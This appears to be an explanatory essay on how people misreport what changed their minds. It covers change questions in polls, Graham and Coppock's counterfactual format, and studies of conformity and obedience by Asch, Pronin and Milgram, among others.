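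The political scientists Graham and Coppock interpret these voters more charitably, as saying that they supported Moore anyway. Survey researchers call it response substitution when people answer a different question from the one asked. A diner who liked the service at a restaurant but hated the food may rate the service "terrible" if nobody asks about the food. Similarly, a question about change has no option for "I still support him", so a loyal supporter may choose "more likely" as the closest answer.

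On this account, both errors come from people's current opinions. People hide a change when they recall an old opinion as closer to their present one than it was. If asked how their opinion has changed, they report which side they are on, and so claim a change that may not have occurred.

Pollsters often ask change questions. Graham and Coppock's research assistant found nearly 200 in American state and national polls from 2017 and 2018, on subjects from health care to players kneeling during the national anthem.

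To test their explanation, Graham and Coppock asked some participants for their opinion first. If people use a change question to express support or disapproval, they should have less need to do so after stating their opinion. Participants who first said how much they supported the politician or policy were about 10 percentage points less likely to claim any change. According to the corrected figures in *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, the drop was 13.5 points among Democrats, 7.9 among Republicans and 2.2 among independents, who may have had less support or disapproval to express. Only the Democrats' figure is clearly different from zero.

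One of the larger shifts concerned Donald Trump's 2017 tax law. After reading a list of its provisions, 70% of Republicans said the information made them more supportive of the law, but only 30% said so if they had first stated their opinion of it. An experiment using the same list detected no effect on support in either party.

### The accusation against Tony Cornish

Graham and Coppock's most detailed example concerns Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom few people outside his district had heard of. They wrote a short profile covering his upbringing and his record on taxes, guns and prison sentences. It ended with a Democratic colleague's accusation that he had made inappropriate sexual comments, which he denied.

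One randomly chosen group read the whole profile and then answered a change question about whether the accusation made them more or less likely to support Cornish against a moderate Democrat. A separate group took part in an experiment in which they were randomly assigned to read the profile with or without the accusation. They then rated how likely they would be to support Cornish, from 1 ("nearly zero") to 7 ("nearly certain").

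| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Said "less likely" | 87% | 24% |
| Said "no change" | 11% | 57% |
| Said "more likely" | 2% | 19% |
| Average effect in the experiment, in scale points | 0.02 | −2.01 |

Answers to the change question suggested that the accusation hurt Cornish among Democrats and made little difference among Republicans, but the experiment showed that it hurt Cornish mainly among Republicans.

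The Democrats reported a change that the experiment did not detect. If 87% of them had dropped by even one point on the scale, the average effect would have been around −0.85. The margin of error around the measured effect runs from −0.61 to 0.65, which rules that out. Some of them may still have been describing a real change in opinion. A Democrat who already rated her chance of supporting a Republican as "nearly zero" could think worse of Cornish after the accusation but have no lower rating to give. Even so, he did not lose her vote, because she was not going to support him anyway.

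The Republicans made the opposite error. If only the 24% who said "less likely" had moved, each would have had to fall by more than eight points to produce an average effect of −2.01, on a scale that spans only six. Even if the average drop was only about 1.4, the low end of the margin of error, each would have had to fall almost the whole length of the scale. It is much more likely that the accusation also put off many of the Republicans who said that it made no difference or made them keener. Only 37 Republicans and 53 Democrats answered the change question in this form, so the percentages are rough, but that imprecision can't explain such a large mismatch.

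Response substitution would explain both errors. Democrats had little reason to like Cornish and used the question to say so. Republicans who still preferred him to a Democrat said nothing had changed, although they liked him less than they would have without the accusation.

### Asking for two opinions

A change question asks people to do three things at once: work out what they think, work out what they would have thought otherwise, and report which way the difference runs. Graham and Coppock propose separating these tasks. Their counterfactual format, for an event that people already know about, has four steps:

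1. The interviewer reminds people of the event.
2. They state their current opinion on an ordinary scale.
3. They imagine that they did not know about the event, and answer the same question again.
4. The researcher subtracts the second answer from the first.

A man who rates his support for a politician at 3 after a scandal, and thinks he would have said 5 without it, believes the scandal lowered his support by two points. He never has to say whether his opinion changed. He also gets to express his opinion in step 2, which should remove the temptation to express it elsewhere.

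Graham and Coppock tried this on 4,034 Americans in late 2019, during Donald Trump's first impeachment. Participants rated their support for impeachment, then rated it again while imagining they did not know that Trump had withheld military aid from Ukraine while pressing its president to investigate the Biden family. Seventy-two per cent gave the same answer both times. On average, people believed the revelations had raised their support by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.

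Nobody could check those beliefs, because most participants had presumably heard the news already. For information that people have not yet heard, Graham and Coppock use a version that starts with an experiment. They randomly choose who sees the information, then ask everyone for an opinion. Those who saw it then answer again as if they had not, while those who did not see it now read it and answer again. The difference between the two groups' first answers gives the true average effect, and the difference between each person's two answers gives the effect that people believe the information had. The researchers can then compare the believed effect with the true one.

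In the Cornish case, Democrats believed the accusation had lowered their support for him by 0.49 points, and Republicans believed it had lowered theirs by 1.07. Democrats still overestimated the effect, which was almost zero among them in the experiment, and Republicans still underestimated theirs, reporting only about half of a large drop. But their answers now correctly implied that he had lost more support among Republicans.

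Graham and Coppock made the same comparison for ten pieces of information, separately for Democrats and Republicans, which gave 20 tests. They scored the change question by subtracting the share of people who said "less" from the share who said "more", then checked whether the result pointed in the same direction as the experiment. The change question pointed the wrong way in 12 of the 20 tests, compared with 3 for the counterfactual format.

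The original article reported that in all three of those errors, neither the believed effect nor the measured one was distinguishable from zero. The errata correct this to two of the three. In the third, Democrats believed they had turned against Cornish, and that believed effect was clearly different from zero.

Counting how often people get the direction wrong is a crude test, because when the true effect is close to zero, its measured direction is partly luck. Random guessing would get about ten of the 20 directions wrong. The comparison may also make the counterfactual format look slightly more accurate than it is, because the first-round answers count towards both the believed effect and the measured one. The size of the errors is more informative. In 6 of the 20 tests, the believed effect differed from the measured effect by more than chance would explain. People using the better format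 are often roughly right, but they still make sizeable mistakes.

### The conviction of Donald Trump

Barari, Coppock and colleagues (2024), in *Did Trump's Indictments Rally His Base?*, used both formats to study Trump's federal indictment for allegedly mishandling classified documents. When asked the change question, Republicans said the indictment had increased their support for him, and Democrats said it had decreased theirs. The counterfactual answers suggested instead that it had slightly lowered his support among Republicans. No experiment could show which result was correct, because researchers can't randomly assign voters to a world without the indictment.

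Trump's criminal conviction the following year allowed a better check. On 30 May 2024 a New York jury found him guilty of 34 felony counts of falsifying business records. Researchers were then partway through a round of interviews with a panel of about 6,000 Americans, whom they interviewed every four weeks. About 38% had answered before the verdict and 62% answered after it. The two groups had looked much alike in earlier rounds, so the early group could serve as a rough control.

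Among people who had backed Trump four weeks earlier, those interviewed after the verdict were 1.5 percentage points more likely to still back him than those interviewed before it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The verdict seems to have had almost no effect on how his supporters intended to vote.

Yet more than 60% of those supporters said that the verdict had made them much more likely to vote for Trump, and only about 2% said less likely. Each answer is hard to refute on its own, because a man who was always going to vote for Trump could have become more determined to do so. But so many reports of a large change, when votes barely moved, resemble the Alabama poll. The wording of the question also matters. When YouGov asked registered voters whether the conviction had led them to rethink their vote, only 7% said that it had.

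The counterfactual format also did badly when it asked for forecasts. Four weeks before the verdict, panel members said how they would vote if the jury convicted Trump and if it acquitted him. About one in ten of his supporters said they would vote for him only if he was acquitted. If they were right, his support among them should have collapsed when the jury convicted him.

The verdict did not widen the gap between Trump's conditional supporters and his other supporters. Even before it, only about 66% of the conditional supporters were still backing him in the new round, compared with 94% of the others. Conditional supporters had also been less reliable than the rest in earlier months. They seem to have had doubts about Trump, and they may have used the question about a conviction to express them. If so, response substitution can affect the format that Graham and Coppock designed to prevent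 it.

One objection is that the before-and-after comparison and the forecasts measure different things. Many voters saw the conviction coming, and some may have adjusted their opinions in advance. Suppose a voter thinks the chance of a conviction is p, and her opinion before the verdict is a weighted average of what she would think in each case:

opinion before the verdict = p × opinion if convicted + (1 − p) × opinion if acquitted

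The change when the verdict arrives is then only part of the full difference between the two outcomes:

change at the verdict = (1 − p) × (opinion if convicted − opinion if acquitted)

If she had put the chance of a conviction at 80%, her opinion would shift by only a fifth of the full effect. Such a small shift could hide a real influence in the panel, but it doesn't explain why the forecasts were wrong. A voter who expected a conviction and would desert Trump over it should have deserted him already, but the conditional supporters were still backing him when they made their forecasts. The verdict also didn't detectably move Trump supporters who had expected an acquittal.

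In Graham and Coppock's format, each person gives one real opinion and one guess, so the difference between them is the person's belief about the effect. Graham and Coppock do not claim that it reveals what really changed the person's mind. Such beliefs can still be useful to a campaign, which might want to know that a tenth of its candidate's supporters think a conviction would be a reason to leave, even if few of them would. When the information is new to most people, a pollster, or a researcher testing whether a chatbot changes minds, can measure the effect itself with a randomised experiment. Such an experiment is no longer possible after a famous event, and unless someone happened to be interviewing people at the time, their beliefs about what changed them may be the only evidence left.

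## Why people see conformity in others and miss it in themselves

People are influenced by what others do as well as by news and arguments, but they are bad at noticing the influence of others. In several well-known experiments, participants denied that the people around them had affected them, or admitted to only part of the effect that the researchers measured. Yet most people see plenty of conformity in everyone else.

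### Denying a measured influence

In experiments described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), the psychologist Solomon Asch put a college student in a classroom with six to eight others and had them all say aloud which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The 123 students tested went along with that wrong answer 36.8% of the time, while people who match such lines without any pressure get fewer than 1% wrong. About a quarter of the students never went along with the majority, and a few did so nearly every time.

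The effect is about as large today. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people and got an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, a record of attempts to repeat the experiment, also lists a 2019 study in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which participants followed the majority 35.4% of the time.

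Before telling his participants about the trick, Asch interviewed 58 of them and asked how often, if ever, they had given the group's answer against their own first choice. Almost all of those who had never yielded said so. Those who had yielded nearly always gave too low a number, and their estimates fell short by four answers on average. It was not unusual for a student who had gone along ten or twelve times to remember doing it only once or twice.

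Poor memory doesn't explain this, because forgetful people should sometimes guess too high. Asch also asked 49 other participants how often they had disagreed with the group, and their answers were too low by less than one on average. He thought most of the shortfall came from unwillingness to admit something unpleasant. Many of these students knew they had yielded, and some could say why, but they misreported how much, perhaps knowingly.

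In a variation on the experiment, Asch gave some participants a partner who answered correctly, and their errors dropped to a quarter of the usual rate. They felt warmly towards the partner and said he inspired confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had resisted the majority.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) measured how the presence of other people affects behavior. Students at New York University sat in separate rooms and discussed their personal problems over an intercom. One man mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later he began to stammer, choke and beg for help. His voice and all the others were recordings, so the researchers could control how many people each student believed were listening.

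Of the students who believed that only they could hear him, 85% reported the seizure before his microphone cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. Afterwards, the students in the larger groups said they had been aware of the others but that this hadn't affected what they did.

Many of the students must have been wrong that the others made no difference to them. The gap between 85% and 31% means that at least 54% of the students in the largest group would have reported the seizure in time if they had thought they were alone. Those two percentages come from groups of only 13 people each, so the real minimum could be nearer 20%, but not zero. The students who went for help promptly may well have been right that the others didn't affect them.

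The students could not tell what the other listeners were doing, so this was not conformity in the strict sense. Darley and Latané thought that each student felt less responsible when others could also act. They questioned the students only after revealing that the seizure was fake, and they acknowledged that shame or hindsight might have affected what the students said they had been thinking.

### Saving energy because the neighbours do

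Embarrassment is a weaker explanation when the conduct is harmless, such as following the neighbours in saving energy at home. For *Normative Social Influence is Underdetected* (2008), Nolan, Schultz and colleagues first surveyed 810 Californians by telephone. People rated how important four reasons were in their decisions to save energy, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (extremely). In separate questions, they said how much they thought saving energy helped the environment, society and their own finances, and how often they thought their neighbours tried to save energy.

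| Reason for saving energy | How important people said it was | Correlation of the related belief with how often they tried to save |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the environment | 3.41 | 0.06 |
| Benefiting society | 3.17 | 0.23 |
| Saving money | 3.07 | 0.03 |
| Other people are doing it | 2.93 | 0.45 |

People ranked their neighbours' behaviour last among their reasons for saving energy, yet the belief that their neighbours saved energy best predicted their own effort. However, that effort was measured by asking people how often they tried to save energy, so the comparison only checks one self-report against another. People who save energy may also assume that their neighbours do the same, which would produce the correlation even if the neighbours influenced nobody. The questions about neighbours' efforts and people's own also had nearly the same wording and used the same scale, which tends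 to raise a correlation.

People's stated reasons also predicted how hard they said they tried, though less strongly. When Nolan and colleagues put everything into one statistical model, beliefs about what other people did were still the best predictor, with a weight of 0.26. How much people said the environment and money mattered to them had weights of 0.17 and 0.15.

A field experiment dealt with most of these problems. The researchers hung messages on doors in San Marcos, California, encouraging residents to take simple steps such as turning off unneeded lights or using fans instead of air conditioning. They randomly assigned each household one of five versions. One reported how many people in the community already took the step (99% for the lights). Three others appealed respectively to the environment, society and the household's budget, and the last gave the advice without a reason.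 The researchers then read the electricity meters themselves.

Over the following month, the 46 households that had read about their neighbours used 12.97 kilowatt-hours a day, compared with 14.17 for all the other households combined, after adjustment for earlier use. The saving was about 8.5%, with a margin of error from roughly 2% to 15%. A month after the last message, these households were still using the least, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

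Interviewers who did not know which message a household had received asked residents how much the information had motivated them to save energy. On a scale from 1 to 4, the message about neighbours scored lowest of the five, at 1.76, and the environmental message scored highest, at 2.07. Only the difference between these two was statistically significant, so it is less certain that residents found the message about neighbours the least motivating. It is safer to conclude that the households that received it, which saved the most energy, gave no sign of having noticed its effect.

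The experiment is less informative about the opposite error, crediting a message with influence it didn't have. Residents who got the environmental message gave it the most credit, yet they used about as much electricity as those who got bare advice. But every household in the experiment received some message, so there is no measure of what residents would have used without one. The environmental message and the bare advice may both have slightly reduced electricity use.

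Later trials have generally found that comparisons with neighbours reduce energy use, though by less than in San Marcos. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (Schultz, Nolan and colleagues, 2018) describes Opower, a company that sends people reports comparing their electricity use with that of similar homes nearby. Across more than 100 deployments, which the company at first ran as randomised trials, the average saving was between 2% and 5%. In one large trial, the effect halved when the reports stopped. But a reanalysis of the company's data found that politically conservative households with high consumption and no record of supporting environmental causes used more electricity after receiving the reports.

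Opower's reports combine the comparison with neighbours with feedback on the household's own use and a mark of approval or disapproval, so the savings can't all be credited to the comparison. Messages about what other people do are also not reliably better than other messages. Schultz and colleagues, who ran the San Marcos experiment, had found that hotel guests reused their towels more often after reading that most guests did so. When Bohner and Schlüter (2014) repeated the towel experiment in two German hotels, in *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*, such messages worked no better than the usual appeal to protect the environment.

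So the influence is real but usually modest. The trials that confirm it measured electricity use and towel reuse, not whether people noticed the influence. The San Marcos interviews are much more relevant to that question than the hundred deployments that followed.

### Looking inward for signs of conformity

The psychologist Emily Pronin (2008), in *How We See Ourselves and How We See Others*, argues that people miss an influence on themselves that they expect to find in others because they judge themselves mainly by introspection and other people mainly by behaviour.

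Suppose a woman buys the same car as two of her colleagues. Looking back, she remembers thinking about the car's handling and repair record but finds no wish to fit in, so she concludes that her colleagues had nothing to do with her decision. Someone else who sees the three identical cars concludes that she conformed. If her colleagues influenced her by making the car familiar, or by making it seem normal to own, she would have had no thought about conforming to remember, so even an honest search of her memory could not reveal their influence.

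This builds on Nisbett and Wilson's argument that people can't observe the causes of their choices, and adds that people still treat looking inward for those causes as conclusive. Pronin and her colleagues call this the introspection illusion. They also use it to explain the bias blind spot, the tendency to see a bias more readily in others than in oneself. Someone who favours a friend's application seldom has the thought "I am favouring a friend", so they usually find no sign of bias when they look inward.

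The obvious rival explanation is vanity, since conforming sounds weak and people like to think well of themselves. Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007), in *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, tried to separate the two explanations. They asked 44 Princeton students how susceptible they were, compared with the average student, to 16 kinds of social influence, from copying a companion's gestures to taking political views from the media. The mean answer was 3.69 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant "the same". Students denied an influence more strongly if independent raters had judged it undesirable, which fits vanity. They also denied it more strongly if the raters thought it worked without people's awareness, which vanity doesn't predict. The two effects were about the same size.

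In another of their studies, 40 students who owned an iPod, then a fashionable music player, read about buying one because friends had one. Some read that this was good because it brings people together, and others read that it was bad because it stops people thinking for themselves. Both groups said social influence had affected their own purchase less than the average student's. Praising conformity made no reliable difference, although with about 20 students in each group, only a large difference would have shown up.

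Plowman's (2020) undergraduate thesis, *Do People Really Think They are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?*, repeated this with 287 students and iPhones. It also tested whether the effect arises because people rate any single person as less conformist than a crowd, by having some students rate a close friend. On a scale where 4 meant the same as the average student, they gave themselves 3.56 and their friends 4.01, so they saw only themselves as less conformist than average. That rules out the explanation about individuals and crowds, but it doesn't rule out vanity, because a vain person might also rate a friend as ordinary.

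The best evidence that introspection explains this difference comes from an experiment in which observers read the other person's written thoughts. At Stanford, 32 students read about three California ballot proposals, each with a note on which party supported it. They wrote down all their thoughts as they read, voted, and then rated how much their party's views had influenced them. Another 32 students each read one of these records and rated how much the party had influenced the person who wrote it.

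Voters rated their party's influence on them at 3.97 out of 7, and observers rated it at 4.84. Voters who had written down more thoughts about their party (such as "I support the Republicans") reported more influence, with a correlation of 0.58. Among observers, the correlation was 0.06. Observers could see the same thoughts but, unlike the voters, evidently didn't treat them as good evidence of whether the person had conformed.

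It is harder to say who was right. The voters sided with their party on an average of 2.38 of the three proposals, and Pronin and colleagues counted anything above 1.5 as conformity. The researchers had chosen proposals that a dozen students thought both parties were equally likely to support. But they did not randomly assign which party backed each proposal, so some voters may have agreed with their party because they shared its reasons.

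A final study asked 92 students what conforming would mean in situations such as a restaurant meal where most of the table orders the Caesar salad. They could define it as considering whether to order the salad too, or as ordering it. They chose the definition based on thoughts 63% of the time when the scenario was about themselves and 38% of the time when it was about someone else. Two people who argue over which of them is the conformist may therefore be using different definitions of conformity.

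Pronin's account fits the iPod and electricity studies better than it fits Asch's experiments. Asch's participants could hear the group's answer and knew what they themselves saw, and many who yielded remembered the conflict well. Because introspection could have revealed the group's influence, their underestimates of how much they conformed look more like reluctance to admit it.

### The media and the medical profession

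Researchers who study mass communication have found the same pattern. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, the sociologist W. Phillips Davison (1983) proposed that people expect a message to affect others more than themselves. He added that they act on this expectation, for example when they want to ban material they are sure would not harm them. His own evidence came from a few small, informal experiments, but the pattern has held up well. Paul, Salwen and Dupagne (2000), in *The Third-Person Effect*, combined 32 studies and found an average effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.50, which is large for this kind of research. This effect is the difference between how much people think messages influence others and how much they think messages influence them, so it does not measure how much the messages influenced anyone.

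Doctors' opinions about gifts from drug companies are a well-known example, and researchers can also study how doctors behave. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001) surveyed 105 doctors in training for *Of Principles and Pens*. Sixty-one per cent said industry promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected.

These figures don't prove that doctors deceive themselves, although they are often quoted as proof. If promotions influence only 39% of doctors, the 61% who say they are unaffected could all be correct, and so could everyone who says that other doctors, as a group, are not immune. To show a contradiction, the survey would have had to ask what share of doctors the promotions influence and get an average answer well above 39%.

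Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The Effects of Pharmaceutical Firm Enticements on Physician Prescribing Patterns*, tracked the use of two drugs at a hospital whose doctors had gone on free trips to resorts, where the manufacturers held symposia about the drugs. Afterwards, the hospital's use of one drug more than tripled and its use of the other more than doubled, which differed markedly from the national trend. Most of the doctors who went had believed that such trips would not change what they prescribed. At least some of them were almost certainly wrong, though a doctor convinced by the evidence in a symposium talk might truthfully say that the free resort stay had no influence.

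A resort holiday is an extreme case. Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied ordinary sales visits, comparing doctors at 19 American teaching hospitals that had restricted the visits with similar doctors elsewhere. In *Association Between Academic Medical Center Pharmaceutical Detailing Policies and Physician Prescribing*, they report that the promoted drugs' share of prescriptions fell by 1.67 percentage points, from about 19%, relative to the comparison group, or roughly one prescription in sixty. A change of that size matters a good deal to a drug company, but a doctor could easily miss it in their own practice, and a colleague who thinks the profession is for sale would be exaggerating.

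### Which rating is wrong?

If people on average rate others as more influenced than themselves, and the "others" are people like them, the two averages can't both be right. The gap alone doesn't show whether people underestimate the influence on themselves, overestimate the influence on others, or both. To find out, researchers need to measure how much people are actually influenced.

In one of the experiments by Pronin and colleagues, 44 Princeton students voted on 18 proposals about university life. Before each vote, they read whether a panel of fellow students supported the proposal, and the researchers varied the panel's position at random. A student who ignored the panel would match it on about half the proposals, or 9, but the average student matched it on 10.55.

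Matching the panel is not the same as following it, since some matches are luck, as in the card-sorting experiment. If c of a student's votes follow the panel and it has no effect on the rest, half of the rest will match anyway, so

c + (18 − c)/2 = 10.55

and c is 3.1. The panel decided about three votes out of 18. If some students voted against it out of contrariness, it influenced more votes than that.

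Each student then saw their own voting record next to the panel's, followed by what appeared to be another participant's record. This was actually the student's own record, which the researchers had scrambled while keeping the number of matches with the panel the same. Students rated the panel's influence on themselves at 3.07 on a scale from 1 to 7 and its influence on the other person at 3.61. We can't tell which rating is more accurate, because no point on the scale corresponds to three votes. But the researchers also asked students to recall how many times each record had matched the panel. The last column of the table shows these counts converted with the same equation.

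| | Matches with the panel | Votes that followed the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Actual figure, for both records | 10.55 | 3.1 |
| Own record, as recalled | 9.91 | 1.8 |
| Other participant's record, as recalled | 10.98 | 4.0 |

On these figures, students erred in opposite directions about themselves and others, and somewhat more about themselves. The conversion is only an illustration, because nobody asked the students how many votes the panel had decided. Pronin and colleagues also tested only whether the two recollections differed from each other, not whether either was accurate.

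The same numbers are a reason not to trust behaviour too much. A student who ignored the panel would still match it 11 or more times about 24% of the time. An observer who sees 11 matches therefore has very little evidence that this particular student is a follower, and a student who says "I just happened to agree" could easily be right. Behaviour is a good guide to how much a group conformed if researchers know what the group would have done otherwise, but it is poor evidence of whether a single person with three colleagues and a popular car conformed.

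That experiment also relied on self-reports, which its own theory gives reason to doubt. Students said that they had judged themselves by their thoughts and the other person by the votes, and Pronin and colleagues used these statements to explain the gap. They recognised the problem and checked the statements against the students' ratings. The more weight people said they had given to the votes, the more closely their ratings followed the number of matches. On this point, at least, people seem to have known something about how they had reached a judgement.

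In *The Hidden Impact of Conspiracy Theories*, Douglas and Sutton (2008) compared both kinds of rating with a measured effect. One group of students rated how far they and their classmates agreed with claims about the death of Diana, Princess of Wales. A second group from the same course read material promoting conspiracy theories about her death, then rated their own and their classmates' current opinions and what those opinions had been before the reading. The difference between the groups showed how far the material had moved opinion. The second group estimated the effect on their classmates accurately but underestimated the effect on themselves. They probably misremembered their old opinions, as the students who read about spanking did.

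In other research, the gap depends on how people see others. Elashi and Mills (2015), in *Developing the Bias Blind Spot*, asked children aged seven to ten how likely they were to do things like picking their best friend as the winner of a contest that someone else deserved to win. They also asked how likely "a regular kid" was to do the same. Older children showed a bigger gap than younger ones because they expected more bias from the regular kid, while their ratings of themselves were no more favorable. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, which asked about a named child instead, the older children differed by claiming less bias for themselves. The researchers didn't observe how biased the children actually were, so it's unclear whether the older ones were more cynical or better informed.

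The difference people report between their own bias and other people's also depends on how researchers ask. Wang and Jeon (2020), in *Bias in bias recognition*, gave 1,014 adults everyday situations in which an existing opinion might affect a judgement, such as a professor assessing a job candidate whom she likes. Half predicted their own reactions and half predicted someone else's. On a scale from −4 to 4, where 0 meant no bias, people expected an average of 0.26 from others and 0.02 from themselves. In a later study, the gap faded when people predicted both reactions side by side, so some of it may come from people not having thought about the comparison.

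### The case that gullibility is overrated

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks the error lies mostly in how people judge others. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017) and the book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are generally good at deciding whom and what to believe. They check a claim against their existing beliefs, look for reasons, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. When these checks go wrong, he thinks, people more often reject something true than accept something false. Propaganda, advertising and political campaigns mostly fail to change minds, and work best when they tell people what they were already inclined to believe.

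Experiments on election campaigns support him. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments on canvassing, mail and other contact. Their best estimate of the average effect on whom people voted for was zero. On that evidence, a voter who says leaflets work on other people but not on her is mistaken only about the other people. The average could be zero because campaigns win some voters and lose as many others, but a campaign with that result has little control over the public.

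Asch's experiment can also be read Mercier's way, though it is often cited as proof that people are sheep-like. The participants gave the right answer on nearly two-thirds of the critical rounds. According to the British Psychological Society, a review found that 16 of 20 recent textbooks mentioned the 75% of participants who yielded at least once, and none mentioned the 95% who defied the group at least once. Asch disliked the idea that people submit to suggestion uncritically. He wondered whether earlier researchers, "in their enthusiasm for a theory", had themselves been suggestible, and whether their participants had just given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

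Mercier's argument is mainly about belief, however, while much of the evidence for denial is about conduct. Many of the students who went along with the group in Asch's experiments never believed that the lines matched. The bystanders did not come to think that a man having a seizure needed no help, and people can run fewer fans and lights because their neighbours do, without changing their minds about anything. Someone could therefore overestimate how easily other people are fooled and still underestimate how readily they themselves go along with others. A single question about "being influenced" would not distinguish these two mistakes.

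To find out whether people misjudge a particular influence on themselves, on others or on both, researchers would have to measure its actual effect and collect both estimates in the same units. They could show an advertisement to a random half of a large sample and then ask everyone whether they support the policy it promotes. Those who saw it would also say whether they would have supported the policy without it, and how many of every 100 viewers they think it won over, minus any it put off.

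Suppose support is 4 points higher among people who saw an advertisement than among people who didn't. If viewers' answers about themselves imply a rise of 1 point and their guesses about other viewers average 15, they underestimate the effect on themselves by 3 points and overestimate the effect on others by 11. If their guesses about others average 4, only their self-reports are wrong. If the advertisement had no effect, the people who said "it doesn't work on me" were right. The errors may well differ for a leaflet, a free lunch, or a group whose members all give the same wrong answer when comparing the lengths of lines.

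## Milgram's experiments: protesting and obeying at once

Many of the students who gave the group's wrong answer in Asch's experiments knew they were giving in but didn't say so. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962, people told the experimenter they objected to his orders, and many of them obeyed anyway. Milgram had started from Asch's work. According to W. W. Norton's textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority*, he wondered whether the same kind of pressure could make people do something much worse than misreport the length of a line, such as give someone electric shocks.

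### The first version

The version of the experiment in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) had 40 participants, all men aged 20 to 50 from New Haven and nearby towns. They had answered a newspaper advertisement or a letter asking for volunteers for a study of memory and learning. Each received $4.50 for turning up, and the experimenter told him he could keep it whatever happened next.

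Each participant met an experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered man of 47 who posed as another volunteer. Both worked for Milgram. The experimenter said the study was about how punishment affects learning, and the participant and the other man drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the participant always got that part. He then watched the experimenter strap the learner into a chair in the next room and fix an electrode to his wrist. The experimenter said that the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause "no permanent tissue damage".

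The teacher sat down at a shock generator with a row of 30 switches, which went up in steps of 15 volts from 15 to 450. The labels began at "Slight Shock" and reached "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches had only "XXX". The learner never received a shock, but the teacher got a real one of 45 volts as a sample. The lesson then went as follows:

1. The teacher read out a list of word pairs, then tested the learner by giving him the first word of a pair and four possible partners.
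2. The learner, who was out of sight, pressed a button to answer. He followed a script and got about three answers wrong for every one he got right.
3. After each wrong answer, the teacher announced the voltage and pressed the switch. For the next wrong answer, he moved one switch up.
4. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, and after that he made no sound at all.

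When a teacher objected, the experimenter had four replies, which Milgram called prods, and used each one only if the one before had failed. The first was "Please continue", the second was that the experiment required the teacher to go on, the third was that it was absolutely essential, and the fourth was "You have no other choice, you must go on". If the teacher still refused after the fourth, the experimenter ended the session.

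Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men refused to go beyond 300, four refused after 315, and five more dropped out between 330 and 375. The other 26, or 65%, pressed every switch. Nine of the 14 refusals came straight after the learner had pounded on the wall. With only 40 participants, the margin of error around the 65% runs from about 50% to 78%.

### What changed the rate

Milgram later ran more than twenty variations. In the table, the figures for the pilot study and for friends and relatives come from Russell (2024), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*. The rest come from Milgram's publications, including his 1974 book.

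| Version | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Teacher can't see or hear the learner (pilot study) | Nearly all |
| Participant helps while someone else presses the switches | 92.5% |
| Learner pounds on the wall (the 1963 version) | 65% |
| Learner screams and complains about his heart | 65% |
| Learner sits in the same room | 40% |
| Teacher has to hold the learner's hand on a shock plate | 30% |
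| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | About 20% |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 15% |
| Two other "teachers" refuse first | 10% |
| Teacher chooses the voltage | 2.5% |

Popular accounts usually mention only the 65%, as Scientific American's *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* points out. The last row is the closest thing Milgram had to a control group. Participants chose the shock level themselves, and only one in 40 gave the highest shock, so the orders account for most of what happened in the other versions. The comparison is rough, because he ran the variations over nearly ten months and the experimenter kept to his script less and less, but a gap of more than 60 percentage points is far too big for that to explain.

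No single figure, including 65%, measures how obedient people are. *Meta-Milgram*, a 2014 synthesis of 21 of the variations, found that 43.6% of the 740 participants obeyed to the end, so most disobeyed. That average depends on which variations Milgram chose to run, and the 65% depends on how he tuned the procedure. Drawing on Milgram's papers, Russell shows that Milgram wanted his first official experiment to produce as much obedience as possible. But nearly everyone in the pilot went to 450 volts, and he needed some people to stop before he could measure what made a difference. He therefore added the pounding on the wall. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique, argues that he constructed a bleak story about human nature and reported his results selectively to fit it, but accepts that the experiments show that situations influence people.

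### Resistance on the recordings

Many of the men carried on in great distress, although Milgram had expected people either to carry on or to stop, according to their consciences. A few stayed calm throughout. Observers behind one-way mirrors saw men sweat, tremble, stutter, bite their lips and dig their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen of the 40 had fits of nervous laughter, and three of those became uncontrollable seizures, one so violent that the experimenter had to halt the session. One observer described a businessman who arrived smiling and confident but within 20 minutes was a twitching, stuttering wreck. He pressed his fist to his forehead and muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", but he obeyed to the end.

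*Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023) includes this kind of conflict in its definition of obedience. A person obeys when a legitimate authority demands something that seems immoral and the person feels torn but complies. By that definition, a man who hated what he was doing was a typical case of obedience.

Milgram taped most of the sessions, and the sociologist Matthew Hollander transcribed 117 of them to find out how people resisted. Jarrett (2015) lists the six ways he found in *The six forms of resistance shown by participants in Milgram's notorious "obedience studies"*. Three were indirect: falling silent, groaning or swearing when the learner cried out, and laughing after an order. The other three were speaking to the learner, questioning or warning the experimenter, and saying outright that they wanted to stop. People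 who obeyed to the end used all six, as Barncard (2015) reports in *Infamous study of humanity's 'dark side'*, but those who eventually refused had started resisting earlier and in more ways.

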